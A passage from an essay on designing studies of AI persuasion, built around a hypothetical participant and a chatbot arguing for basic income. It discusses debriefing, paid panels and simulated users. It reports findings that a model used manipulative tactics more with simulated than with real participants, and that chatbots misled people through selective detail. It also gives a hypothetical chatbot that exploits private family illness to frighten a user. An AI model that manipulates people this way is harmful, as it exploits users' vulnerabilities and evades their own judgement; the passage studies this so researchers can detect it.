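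Researchers can limit the harm by choosing a topic on which nobody has to act soon, correcting false claims on the same day, explaining everything at the end, and then letting people change their last decision. Costello and colleagues' results on correcting false beliefs are encouraging, but they measured belief right after the correction, and belief ended up lower than before the study. If the explanation leaves Ruth more hostile to basic income than she was at the start, it has influenced her too.

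A new preference may be impossible to correct. If Ruth has come to care more about poor people, there is no false statement to take back. The researchers can tell her how it happened and give her the best case against the policy, but she decides what to do with that information. This is a good reason to test a small number of people first, and to stop if many are upset when they learn the truth.

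Disclosure also conflicts with the delayed check. Once Ruth knows the study was about AI persuasion, she is more likely to recognise the question in the household survey as part of it, and she may choose with the researchers in mind. The half of the persuaded group that hasn't been told gives a more reliable measure of how much of the change lasted, but the study gets that measure by keeping them uninformed the longest.

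### Paid panels and simulated users

At $12 an hour, $3 is only 15 minutes' pay. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest studying acts such as vaccination and dieting, which are harder than signing petitions or giving away small bonuses. Researchers could also raise the payment to $60 but carry out the decisions of only one participant in twenty. The average cost to participants would be the same, though some might treat the offer as a lottery ticket and choose carelessly.

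Panels also pay people to have the conversation. In Velez and colleagues' field experiment, economic problems came up in only 1.8% of conversations, and the chatbot looking for chances to mention basic income did so in about 3.4%. Ruth's study would show what happens after someone spends ten minutes listening to an AI argue for basic income. To estimate the effect on a population, researchers would also need to know how often people have such conversations.

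Replacing Ruth with another AI playing her part would be much cheaper. PRISM-X, a study of four chatbots by Kirk and colleagues, tried this by having GPT-4o imitate each participant. Overall, the simulated users ranked the chatbots in the same order as the real users. But after holding their own conversations, they picked the same favourite as the person they were imitating only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

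A simulated Ruth also has no rent to pay, so she loses nothing by turning down $3. The simulation may produce the sentence "I'd rather the campaign had it" because people like Ruth often write such things. Her choice is therefore another hypothetical answer, and we have no reason to expect it to separate politeness from preference.

Simulated users may not show how the persuading AI behaves with people. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones. Simulations are still useful for finding broken instructions before real people take part. Velez and colleagues also replayed participants' earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would bring up basic income. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the lowest third. But they were no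 more persuaded, which the replays could not have shown.

### When a manipulated preference passes every test

Suppose Ruth's chatbot had frightened her. It learned that her father was ill and kept suggesting that he would die poor and ashamed without a basic income. A year later, she gives the campaign $20 a month. She has read the research, knows what the chatbot did and is glad it did. Her preference meets the standard for genuine preference change, but the chatbot still manipulated her.

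Ruth's approval doesn't settle the matter, because the chatbot helped form the views behind it. Before the conversation, when she sent $5 to the campaign against basic income, she might have refused to talk to the chatbot if she had known it would change her mind. People can also come to endorse a view simply because they have held it for a year and made friends who share it.

Condemning every influence that changes what people want would be too strict. Parents and schools deliberately influence people in this way, and Kanwal and Tran point out that public health campaigns do too. They argue that the question for AI is which forms of influence are acceptable. Costly choices can't be used to determine this, since Ruth's $20 would look the same if a patient, honest chatbot had persuaded her with good evidence.

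Researchers therefore have to judge the conversation separately, using the transcript. They can check whether the AI hid its aim, made false claims, used fear or guilt, or exploited something private she had told it. Checking facts alone isn't enough, because an AI can mislead people by describing one option in detail and saying little about the others, as the chatbots did with the e-books.

Asking participants whether the AI was honest is a poor substitute. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI and expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Someone in Ruth's position may sincerely report that the chatbot treated her fairly and keep paying for what it led her to want, without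 ever noticing what it did.
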